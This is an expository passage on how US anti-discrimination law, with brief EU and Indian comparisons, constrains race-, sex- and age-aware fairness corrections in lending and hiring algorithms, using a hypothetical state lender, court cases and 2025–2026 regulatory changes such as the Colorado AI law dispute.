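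Lenders without racial data sometimes guess race from surnames and addresses, but wrong guesses can hide much of a gap in approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 80 percent of good borrowers in one group and 60 percent in another. If the guess is wrong for one in five people in each group, and the errors are unrelated to who gets a loan, an audit would show rates of 77 and 65 percent, a gap of about 12 points instead of 20.

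Alice Xiang points out in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021) that most methods for reducing bias need protected traits or proxies for them, while discrimination law prefers decisions made without them. A court could therefore allow a biased algorithm and forbid the correction. Xiang cites a proposed federal housing rule that would have protected algorithms from some discrimination claims if they did not use protected traits or close proxies. This would have rewarded lenders and landlords for deleting the race field. The final rule omitted the protection.

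### Choosing the model with the smaller gap

Now suppose the lender tests a second model, which adds applicants' history of paying rent. Neither model uses race, and both have one cutoff for everyone. The new model approves 450 good borrowers in group $a$ (75 percent) and 280 in group $b$ (70 percent), with about as many bad loans as before. That is ten more good borrowers overall, and the gap between the groups falls from 20 points to 5. The lender chooses the new model partly because it narrows the gap.

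Kim argues that a choice like this need not be discrimination. Building a model involves many decisions about data, targets and methods, and two models can be equally accurate overall while disagreeing about individuals. No single "correct" model exists before the designer thinks about race, so an applicant in group $a$ whom the old model would have approved has not lost anything he was entitled to. If the rent data also remove an unfair obstacle, such as a score that penalizes people who have never had a credit card, the lender has improved the test for every applicant.

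Kim differs from other defenders of these methods mainly in her starting point. They ask whether a correction can be justified as affirmative action, and so concede that it discriminates against white people and put a heavy burden on the lender. Kim would first ask whether the lender has made any individual decision by race, because if it has not, it has nothing to justify. She also thinks the heavier test could discourage developers from looking for bias.

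The best objection comes from *Feeney*, where the test is whether officials acted at least partly "because of" an effect on a group. The lender did want to change how approvals were divided between the races. The majority in the Harvard case also warned universities that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", and a critic could call the new model an indirect preference for group $b$. But officials can want good borrowers in both groups to have similar chances without wanting fewer loans for group $a$, although the same model may serve both aims.

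A dispute over admissions at Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, a selective public school in Virginia, shows how close the question is. The school board dropped the entrance exam and guaranteed places to top students from every middle school, partly to make the student body more diverse. Admissions staff did not see applicants' race. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73 to 54 percent. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023 because Asian American applicants still did better than applicants overall and because, it found, the board had not meant to harm them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, objected that the first reason would permit deliberate discrimination against any group that remained successful.

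The lender would win under the appeals court's approach, because group $a$ still has the higher approval rate. Under Alito's approach, a court would look harder at why the lender switched. The lender's strongest answer would be that rent payments predict repayment well, and that it would have wanted the new model even if the racial gap had stayed the same.

The timing of a correction also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58 percent of white candidates and 32 percent of Black candidates passed, and no Black candidate scored high enough on either exam to be promoted immediately. The city threw out the results because it feared that Black firefighters would sue. White candidates and one Hispanic candidate, many of whom had studied for months, then sued the city.

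The Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. It held that the city had acted because of race and could do so only with a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for discrimination. Besides a statistical gap, the city needed strong evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had rejected an equally good alternative with a smaller gap.

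Ho and Xiang include *Ricci* among the decisions that threaten algorithmic fairness, and it does make discarding a model's results risky. But the Court decided the case under an employment statute, left the constitutional question open, and said that an employer may consider how to design a fair test for every race before giving it. The lender should therefore compare models on old applications, before anyone has received a decision that the new model would reverse. If it approves 560 people in group $a$ and then reruns the scores because too many of those approved are white, its conduct looks much more like New Haven's.

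### Using race only in training

A designer can also use race to set the model's weights and then ignore each person's race when scoring them, as in Yang and Dobbie's correction for proxies. Two applicants who differ only in race get the same score. The Supreme Court has not said whether this counts as a racial classification. A lender using this method could argue that it never treats an individual differently by race. A challenger could answer that race helped determine every score, since the lender used it to choose the weights.

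The lender has a stronger argument if it uses race to remove a distortion, as in the example where ZIP code had no effect of its own on missed court dates, than if it searches for weights that produce a fixed racial mix. Applicants can't see the procedure in either case, so a court would probably have to examine what the training was designed to achieve.

Ho and Xiang think training methods like this carry less legal risk but may work badly. They imagine a technology company that predicts job performance partly from how many optional computer science courses candidates took. Minority students take fewer of these courses because they feel unwelcome there, so the number of courses is a poor predictor of how well they will do the job. Suppose each extra course predicts two more points of performance for majority candidates and none for minority candidates. A model that ignores race might give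 everyone 1.6 points per course. A minority candidate who had taken five fewer courses would then score eight points lower, even though the missing courses don't predict worse performance for minority candidates.

A model given the candidate's race could weight the courses correctly for each group. It might be both fairer and more accurate, so Ho and Xiang doubt that a method that doesn't use race at the scoring stage is narrowly tailored. Their point about accuracy is sound, but the legal conclusion follows only if strict scrutiny applies to that method. If a court decides that the method does not classify anyone by race, the designer doesn't have to show narrow tailoring. The more accurate model would face a harder test because it explicitly scores the same transcript differently depending on the candidate's race.

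### Separate cutoffs as extra points

Separate cutoffs are the easiest correction to explain and the hardest to defend. If $s$ is an applicant's score, lowering the cutoff for group $b$ from 65 to 50 is the same as giving everyone in that group 15 extra points:

$$s \ge 50 \quad \text{is the same as} \quad s + 15 \ge 65$$

The Supreme Court rejected a similar bonus in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), where the University of Michigan automatically gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale. On the same day, in *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the Court let Michigan's law school consider race as a flexible part of an individual review. Together, the rulings favored vague uses of race over measurable ones, which is a problem for algorithms. Some defenders of algorithmic fairness compare it to *Grutter* because race would be only one of many factors. Ho and Xiang answer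 that the rejected Michigan system also considered grades, test scores, essays and more. The comparison is even weaker now that the Harvard decision has ended nearly all use of race in admissions.

The Supreme Court held in a 1993 case about city contracts in Jacksonville, Florida, that unequal treatment is an injury in itself. The challengers did not have to prove that they would otherwise have won a contract. The lender's policy could therefore injure people in group $a$ even if, as the lender might say, none of them loses a loan because it can lend to everyone above the cutoffs. Being able to lend to all of them does make the policy less harmful than using race to award a limited number of university places.

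Strict scrutiny would also require the lender to consider methods that don't use race. It could lower the cutoff to 50 for everyone. If that approved 540 good borrowers in group $a$ and 320 in group $b$, the rates would be 90 and 80 percent, and the gap would fall to 10 points. But the lender might make 105 more bad loans instead of 60. The model with rent data did better, leaving a gap of 5 points at little cost. A lender that knew about such a model would struggle to show that separate racial cutoffs were necessary.

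### Repairing past discrimination

The lender has a stronger case if it caused the gap. The leading decision is *City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co.* (1989). Richmond, Virginia, required its prime construction contractors to subcontract at least 30 percent of each contract's value to minority-owned businesses. The city's population was half Black, but minority-owned firms had received only 0.67 percent of its prime construction contracts over five years. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement and held that strict scrutiny applies even when a city uses race to help minorities.

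The Court said that Richmond had compared the wrong groups in its two percentages, because most residents are not building contractors. The city should have compared the minority firms that were qualified and available for the work with those that got it. Richmond had not shown who discriminated or how much, and the 30 percent figure did not correspond to any measured harm. The city's list of minorities included Aleuts, an Indigenous people of Alaska, without evidence that any had ever lived in Richmond. The Court added that a city could act against discrimination in its own contracting, or against private discrimination that its money was helping to sustain, if it had strong evidence.

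*Croson* is useful to a designer because equal opportunity uses roughly the comparison that the Court wanted. Demographic parity would compare the lender's approvals with all applicants, much as Richmond compared contracts with all residents. The true positive rate is calculated only from applicants who would repay, which is the best definition of a qualified borrower. Group $b$'s rate is 60 percent and group $a$'s is 80 percent, a ratio of 0.75. Consultants who study public contracts after *Croson* compute a similar ratio and often treat anything below 0.80 as a substantial disparity. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its true positive rates are estimates.

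Ho and Xiang propose the contracting cases as the best legal basis for correcting an algorithm by race. A government would have to estimate how much of today's gap comes from its own discrimination, and correct only that much. Suppose the lender once refused applications from group $b$'s neighborhoods, so fewer people there have a record of repaying it. A careful study finds that these refusals explain 8 points of the 20-point gap. The lender could then raise group $b$'s approval rate from 60 to 68 percent, approving 32 more good borrowers instead of the 80 needed for equality.

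This gives agencies a reason to investigate their past, whereas the university cases encouraged them to talk about diversity. It also makes legal responsibility part of the metric. Two lenders with identical scores and gaps could owe their applicants different corrections because only one had discriminated. An agency founded last year might not be permitted to make any racial correction, even if it used credit records shaped by decades of discrimination at private banks.

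The causal estimate will usually be the weak point. Moving from 20 points to 8 depends on knowing what applicants' records would look like if the lender had behaved differently. A challenger's expert could put the number at 3, and it isn't obvious how a judge would choose between the two estimates. An agency that commissions the study also creates evidence that people it once refused might use against it.

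Jason Bent was more hopeful in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020). He concluded that both employment law and the Constitution allow some race-aware methods, including as remedies for past discrimination. Ho and Xiang note that his analysis is mainly about employment law, where he found voluntary affirmative action plans to be the most plausible basis for such methods. An employer's plan is a poor model for a state lender, which must satisfy the Constitution regardless of what an employment statute allows.

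Both articles were published before the Harvard decision. In that decision, the Court still accepted remedies for specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, so the contracting route is still formally available, but it has narrowed.

In *Ultima Services Corp. v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2023), a federal court in Tennessee barred the government from using a presumption in a contracting program that members of certain minorities were disadvantaged, partly because the government had not tied the presumption to specific discrimination. In October 2025, the U.S. Department of Transportation dropped similar presumptions based on race and sex from its program for disadvantaged businesses.

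### The same gap by sex or age

If groups $a$ and $b$ were men and women, the lender would have to show that its correction was substantially related to an important purpose. The Supreme Court upheld such a correction in *Califano v. Webster* (1977), a formula that let retired women exclude more low-earning years from their Social Security calculation than men could, because employers had long underpaid women. Five years later, in *Mississippi University for Women v. Hogan*, it ruled against a women-only nursing school. The state defended the school as compensation for discrimination, but women already earned most nursing degrees. The lender would therefore need evidence that women had faced disadvantages in borrowing, and a general history of sexism would probably not be enough.

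With age bands, almost any plausible reason would be enough. The lender could say that people under 30 have short credit histories and that it wants more of them to start businesses.

A pandemic relief program for restaurants had preferences that fall under three different tiers of scrutiny. For its first 21 days, it gave priority to restaurants owned by women, veterans or people it considered disadvantaged, a category presumed to include many racial minorities. In *Vitolo v. Guzman* (2021), a federal appeals court blocked the racial preference under strict scrutiny and the preference for women under intermediate scrutiny. It left the preference for veterans in place.

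The table gives the likely constitutional position of the state lender. Credit statutes add their own limits.

| Step | Race | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the trait and report the gap | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Choose a neutral model with a smaller gap | Probably allowed, but disputed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Use the trait only in training | Unsettled | Unsettled, with a lighter test | Allowed |
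| Set separate cutoffs | Only to remedy specific, proven discrimination | Possible with good evidence | Allowed for a plausible reason |

Justice Stevens objected to the last row in his dissent in *Adarand* (1995). He found it anomalous that the government could help women more easily than Black Americans, when the main purpose of the Equal Protection Clause was to end discrimination against people freed from slavery. The majority answered that courts need strict scrutiny to tell a genuine remedy from racial favoritism. That explains why judges should examine racial remedies closely, but a designer who reads the tiers as a ranking of concern would still misjudge which gaps the law makes easier to correct. The lender may fix an age gap that worries nobody but may have to leave a racial gap in place.

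### The lawsuit over Colorado's AI law

In 2026, the federal government argued that even a duty to prevent disparities can violate equal protection. It was challenging SB24-205, a 2024 Colorado law that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by AI systems used for important decisions, such as lending and hiring. Companies using these systems also had to assess their effects. On April 9, 2026, xAI, which develops Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over the law. xAI (2026) called it "decidedly not an anti-discrimination law" and argued mainly that it forced developers to express the state's views, but also brought an equal protection claim.

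The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, the Trump administration's first move in court against state regulation of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The department argued that the law failed both strict and intermediate scrutiny. According to its complaint, quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, companies must monitor results, will inevitably find disparities and will adjust their systems to avoid liability, until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". On this account, Colorado was pressing private companies to make demographic adjustments that the state could not make itself.

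The complaint also attacked SB24-205 for not counting some efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" as algorithmic discrimination. The challengers took this exception to mean that the state banned discrimination against some groups and allowed it against others.

The complaint is right that a company that fears a lawsuit over the 80 and 60 percent approval rates may find it cheaper to move a cutoff than to work out what caused the gap. The Supreme Court similarly warned in its 2015 housing case that liability based on statistics alone could push defendants toward quotas.

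But the argument treats every response to a disparity as a separate cutoff. SB24-205 required reasonable care, not equal results, and the complaint itself describes the duty as assessing the risk of "unlawful" differential treatment. A lender could have responded to a disparity by adding rent data or deleting a faulty input. Kim would not call either change discrimination, and a court that agreed would have no reason to apply strict scrutiny. The 2015 decision also upheld disparate-impact claims under the housing statute, despite its warning about quotas, so pressure to examine disparities cannot always be unconstitutional.

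The exception was also narrower than the challengers suggested, since it covered only systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants. Kim notes that courts have allowed employers to seek a more diverse pool of applicants because this does not decide who gets a job. Including "customers" is harder to defend, because a bank expands its pool of customers by approving loans, and the wording might have protected a racial preference in those approvals.

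No judge has ruled on any of this. Colorado did not oppose the Justice Department's entry into the case, and all sides agreed to a pause, which the court granted on April 27. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the old provisions before they took effect and replaced them with narrower ones. The new law drops the requirements for impact assessments and a risk management program, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Two months later, a federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out the repealed law, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

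From January 1, 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. After a refusal, the company must explain the system's role, and the person can ask how to correct inaccurate data (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). These notices could help an applicant whose file lists someone else's unpaid debt, but they would not reveal that the lender approves 80 percent of good borrowers in one group and 60 percent in another, because no single file contains those approval rates.

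Companies still have a reason to look for such gaps. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that, under the new law, developers and users of these systems can be liable for unlawful discrimination under existing statutes, according to their share of the fault. They cannot shift that responsibility to each other by contract. Goodwin expects this to encourage some of the checks the law no longer requires.

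The lawsuit remains open but inactive. The April order bars Colorado from enforcing the old law or its replacement against conduct that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must file that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists January 1 as the deadline for the rules, so the request should be due by late January 2027. As of November 16, 2026, the docket listed no such request, and its only new entry since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. If xAI amends its complaint to challenge the new notices, the court may never decide whether a duty to prevent disparities is itself a racial classification.

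## Private companies, statutes and combined traits

The Equal Protection Clause binds only governments, so a rejected applicant could not sue a private bank under it, even if the bank used exactly the same scores and cutoffs as the state lender. In the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on racial discrimination in inns, theaters and trains because the Fourteenth Amendment did not give Congress power over private owners. Congress later relied on its power over interstate commerce instead, and the antidiscrimination statutes it has passed since the 1960s cover most private employers, lenders and landlords.

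Public funding does not usually turn a private organization's decision into state action. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school was not acting for the state when it fired teachers, even though at least 90 percent of its recent income came from public funds. A private company makes COMPAS, but the Constitution applies when a judge uses its scores. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the Constitution does not generally cover private decisions, and say their framework suits risk assessment better than lending or hiring because private companies usually make the decisions in those two areas.

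### What each statute covers

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and separate acts cover age and disability at work. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has a different list, which includes marital status, age and income from public assistance, as PolicyRisk's *CFPB Tweaks Credit Rules to Fight Hidden Lender Biases* sets out. The Fair Housing Act covers sales, rentals and mortgages. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, lists the traits it protects as race, color, religion, sex, disability, national origin and familial status, which mainly means having children at home. Insurance has no general federal list because Congress left most insurance regulation to the states, and many states let car and life insurers set prices by age and sex.

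| Trait | Constitutional tier | Employment acts | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Fair Housing Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Strict | Yes, without exception | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Intermediate | Yes, with a narrow exception | Yes | Yes |
| Age | Rational basis | Yes, from 40 | Yes, but some scoring systems may use it | No |
| Disability | Rational basis | Yes, with a duty to accommodate | No | Yes, with a duty to accommodate |
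| Religion | Strict, if a law singles it out | Yes, with a duty to accommodate | Yes | Yes |
| Marital status | Rational basis | No | Yes | No |
| Income | Rational basis | No | Only income from public assistance | No |

A designer who applied the constitutional ranking to a private employer would go wrong first on age and disability. Under the Constitution, Massachusetts could retire Robert Murgia at 50 despite his good health. But Western Air Lines lost under the federal age act in *Western Air Lines v. Criswell* (1985) after making its flight engineers retire at 60. The airline had to show either that nearly all engineers over 60 were unsafe or that it could not practically assess them individually. This test is close to the one Justice Marshall had wanted for Murgia.

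*Cleburne* helps explain this reversal. The Court left disability in the lowest tier partly because legislatures were already protecting disabled people. It was deciding who should deal with discrimination, so the low tier should not be read as a finding that the discrimination does little harm.

The tiers can still limit the statutes when the employer is a state. Congress can let people sue states for damages only when it is enforcing the Fourteenth Amendment. Because age and disability get lenient review under that amendment, the Court held in 2000 and 2001 that state employees, unlike private employees, cannot sue their employers for damages under the federal age act or the employment part of the disability act.

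Title VII protects against sex discrimination almost as strictly as race discrimination, so the gap between them is smaller than under equal protection. It lets an employer hire by sex only where sex is a genuine requirement of the job, and it has no such exception for race. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from work that exposed them to lead. The Court rejected the policy because the women could make batteries as well as the men.

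The statutes also differ on whether a metric should test for bias in one direction or both. Title VII protects everyone equally, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Court unanimously held that members of a majority group need no more evidence than anyone else to bring a claim. The age act only bars favoring younger workers over older ones, so an employer may favor a worker of 60 over one of 45, as the Court confirmed in 2004. A lender may use age in a statistically sound scoring system as long as it doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over, which means the lender may mark down a 22-year-old for being young.

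A fairness metric sometimes shouldn't ignore disability. Suppose a hiring tool scores recorded interviews partly by how fast people speak. A similarity function that gives disability no weight will still treat an applicant who stutters as very different from a fluent one, because their speeds differ. The employer may have to drop the speed measure for that applicant or offer another kind of interview, and either change requires taking the disability into account.

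### A true average that the law ignores

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required women to pay 14.84 percent more into its pension fund than men on the same salary, for the same monthly pension. The department's reason was that women live longer on average, so their pensions cost more.

In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that women live longer than men on average and still ruled for the women. Title VII forbids discrimination against "any individual", and no individual woman could know that she would live as long as the average woman. A woman who died at 68 had paid for years of pension that she never collected. The Court asked only whether the department would have treated the same person differently if she had been a man, so it did not have to weigh the fit between sex and lifespan as a court would under intermediate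 scrutiny.

The Court rejected the objection that equal contributions make men subsidize women. It reasoned that lower-risk people always subsidize higher-risk people in group insurance, and that nobody would let an employer charge by race even though race also predicts lifespan. Five years later, it held that an employer could not collect equal contributions from men and women and then pay women less each month.

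Applied to a metric, *Manhart* removes sex from the inputs and gives it no weight in the similarity function. Two employees who differ only in sex must pay the same pension contribution, even if that amount matches neither sex's average cost. This settles, for employment, a conflict that the constitutional cases leave open. Pennsylvania adds a point for being male to its sentencing score, but an employer could not add a point for being female to a score that predicts how long someone will stay in a job, however good the data.

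*Manhart* does not cover a tool that leaves out sex but penalizes gaps in employment, which are more common among women. A challenge to that tool would have to rely on disparate impact law.

### The law closest to group metrics

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both excluded far more Black workers than white ones. The Supreme Court held that the requirements violated Title VII even without an intent to discriminate, whereas a constitutional claim needs proof of discriminatory purpose. Congress added this rule to Title VII in 1991.

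A claim now has three steps, and each has a rough counterpart in an audit. The worker first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. That is demographic parity with some tolerance:

$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)} \ge 0.8$$

Here $\hat{Y}=1$ means the employer selects the applicant, and $a$ is the group with the highest rate. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with "business necessity". For a predictive tool, this usually means a validation study. At the third step, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that is equally effective and has a smaller disparity, but which the employer refuses to adopt. An auditor would look for such an alternative by comparing models, as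 the state lender did when it tried adding rent payments.

No tier of constitutional scrutiny treats a neutral rule this way, so disparate impact is a much better legal model for group fairness than equal protection. However, the federal government has been trying to dismantle this part of discrimination law.

Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, aims to end disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", in the words quoted by Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Because a president cannot repeal a statute, agencies have changed their own rules and enforcement. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, decided to stop investigating disparate impact claims. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that may have "inherent biases", according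 to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers programs that receive federal money. This may matter most for risk assessment tools, since many police departments and courts take Justice Department grants. HUD (2026), which proposed a similar repeal in August, points out that since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. That left the department to enforce the disparate impact rules, which it can no longer do.

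In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) deleted the "effects test" from its lending rules. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces that test back to 1977. The change took effect on July 21, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. The bureau's best argument is that the credit statute lacks the effects wording that the Supreme Court relied on when it approved disparate-impact claims in employment and housing. But for almost fifty years, regulators read the credit statute as allowing such claims.

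Two lawsuits challenge the rule. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) opened the first, in Washington, D.C. Its plaintiffs include two firms that help lenders look for bias in their models and that expect to lose business. According to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second on October 29. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that banks will no longer have a legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias. That overstates the change for mortgages, which the Fair Housing Act also covers.

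Housing law has changed less. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its disparate-impact rules and leaving the standard to the courts, but it had not finalized the repeal by August. Even a final repeal would leave the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in place, so Kelly (2026), in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, advises housing providers to keep checking their policies for discriminatory effects.

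The most ambitious step is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June 9 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The office concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race, much as the department had argued about Colorado's AI law. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and courts would presume that aptitude tests and background checks are related to the job.

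This is close to rational basis review. The office is right that workers must identify the practice that caused the disparity, because the statute requires it. But "convenient" is a very odd reading of "necessity", and *Griggs* itself held that good intentions do not make a practice lawful if it keeps people out for no good reason. If courts adopted the office's reading, an employer could probably defend a résumé screener by showing almost any plausible link to the work.

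They have not adopted it so far. Private plaintiffs can still bring these claims under Title VII, as a lawyer explains in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, has dropped the guidelines from its hiring rules. The EEOC planned to rescind them in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency sent the rescission to the White House for review. Employers would then no longer have the official method for validating a test, though they could still lose a lawsuit over one.

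In one such lawsuit, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's AI screening software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims over race, age and disability continue. The following year, she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. That claim is vulnerable because two federal appeals courts have held that the age act's disparate-impact provision protects employees but not applicants.

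The Supreme Court could bring further change. It is due to consider the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions case, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it, arguing that it forces lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A national lender may soon need to run a test in one state that federal regulators regard as a step toward discrimination.

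### When two traits combine

Both the tiers and the statutes list traits one at a time. No court has given Black women a tier of their own, although a law that named them would face strict scrutiny because it used race. The beer law in *Craig v. Boren* burdened men under 21, a combination of sex and age, and the Court applied the test for sex. So when a government names a combined group, the strictest tier among the group's traits seems to apply. But a predictive tool can harm a combined group without naming any group.

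Suppose a hiring tool produces these results:

| Applicants | Applied | Selected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| White men | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All Black applicants | 200 | 85 | 42.5% |
| All white applicants | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All women | 200 | 85 | 42.5% |
| All men | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The ratio is 0.85 for both race and sex, so the tool passes the four-fifths test on each. For Black women compared with any of the other three groups, the ratio is 0.70, which fails.

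The test can miss a much larger disparity. If 100 Black women, 400 Black men, 400 white women and 400 white men apply, the tool could reject every Black woman and select half of each other group. It would then select 40 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of white applicants, and also 40 percent of women and 50 percent of men. Both ratios would be exactly 0.80, so the tool would still pass.

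General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, so when it laid off its newest workers in the 1970s, Black women lost their jobs. Five of them sued. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a federal judge refused to let them combine race and sex. He rejected the sex claim because the company had hired white women, and told the plaintiffs to pursue the race claim alongside a case brought by Black men. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw based her 1989 account of "intersectionality" partly on this decision. Some later courts have accepted combined claims under Title VII, but under guidance on the federal guidelines, employers did not have to compare subgroups such as Black women. New York City requires those comparisons in audits of automated hiring tools.

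Software can show the same pattern. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The highest error rate of any program was 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

Combined traits are hard to test in practice because the number of groups multiplies. Two sexes, five racial groups, three age bands and disability status make 60 groups. With 1,200 applicants, the average group has 20 people, and chance alone would typically shift a selection rate of 50 percent by about 11 points. Wang replies that an auditor need only test the combinations that matter in the setting. Crenshaw made her point with just two races and two sexes. This approach is sensible, but it relies on the auditor to know which combinations matter, and it will miss disparities in groups that nobody thought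 to test.

Wang also argues that the harm to Black women is distinct, not simply racism added to sexism. If so, even a full table of selection rates could miss part of it. A tool might select Black women at the same rate as everyone else but steer them toward lower-paid jobs, so an auditor would also have to check which jobs they were selected for.

### How far the ranking travels

The European Union also ranks traits, mainly by how many areas of life its laws cover for each one. Its directive on race, from 2000, applies to work, education, social security, housing and other goods and services. For sex, the directives cover work and most goods and services. For religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, the main directive covers only work. Race therefore comes first and age near the bottom, as in the United States, but religion is in the lowest group instead of the top one. All of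 these directives bind private companies as well as governments.

European law separates direct discrimination, which treats someone worse because of a trait, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage. The employment directive lets countries allow different treatment by age if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Nguyen and colleagues take the ban on direct discrimination to mean that race, sex and age should all stay out of a model's inputs, which is therefore wrong for age. Their reading is closer to right for sex. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different prices, which took the principle of *Manhart* well beyond the workplace.

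They also suggest that a model which survives a European claim of indirect discrimination would probably survive strict scrutiny, since both tests consider whether there are less harmful alternatives. But the European test applies to neutral rules with unequal effects, so an American court would learn little from it about a model that uses race as an input. The European test also accepts any legitimate aim, while strict scrutiny requires a compelling one.

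They make a larger error about the EU's AI Act, writing that it bans tools that predict whether a person will offend and inferring that no such tool may use demographic features. Article 5 bans these predictions only when they are based solely on profiling or on someone's personality traits and characteristics. It exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. Annex III lists tools that help police assess the risk of reoffending without relying solely on profiling as "high-risk" systems, which the Act regulates but does not ban. A tool like COMPAS, which draws heavily on criminal records, might well belong in that category if a person also assessed each case.

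The Act also contains no general list of forbidden inputs for the tools it allows. A separate directive on police data bans profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as race, religion or health, but its list of sensitive data omits age and sex. European law therefore seems to have something like tiers for prediction by the police, with race above sex and age.

The American ranking leaves out caste, the hereditary status that has long shaped access to education, work and credit in India. A lender there that copied the American list might treat surnames as harmless data, although they can reveal caste. The Indian constitution forbids the state to discriminate on grounds of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth, and it does not sort these grounds into tiers.

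Indian and US law differ more over how governments may correct for disadvantage. Indian governments reserve college places and public jobs for disadvantaged castes. Nguyen and colleagues call this constitutionally mandated and conclude that caste probably passes their threshold for group parity. The constitution requires reserved seats in legislatures but only permits quotas for jobs and college places. A quota sets a minimum share, so it resembles a one-sided version of demographic parity and implies nothing about equal error rates. In 2008, the Supreme Court of India upheld a 27 percent quota in national universities and declined to apply American strict scrutiny to it.

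That court has also gone further than the US Supreme Court on unintended effects. In *Lt. Col. Nitisha v. Union of India* (2021), the army had belatedly opened permanent careers to women officers, then required women in their forties to meet a fitness standard that men had met at 25 to 30. The court held that this was unconstitutional indirect discrimination and did not require the women to prove that the army meant to exclude them.
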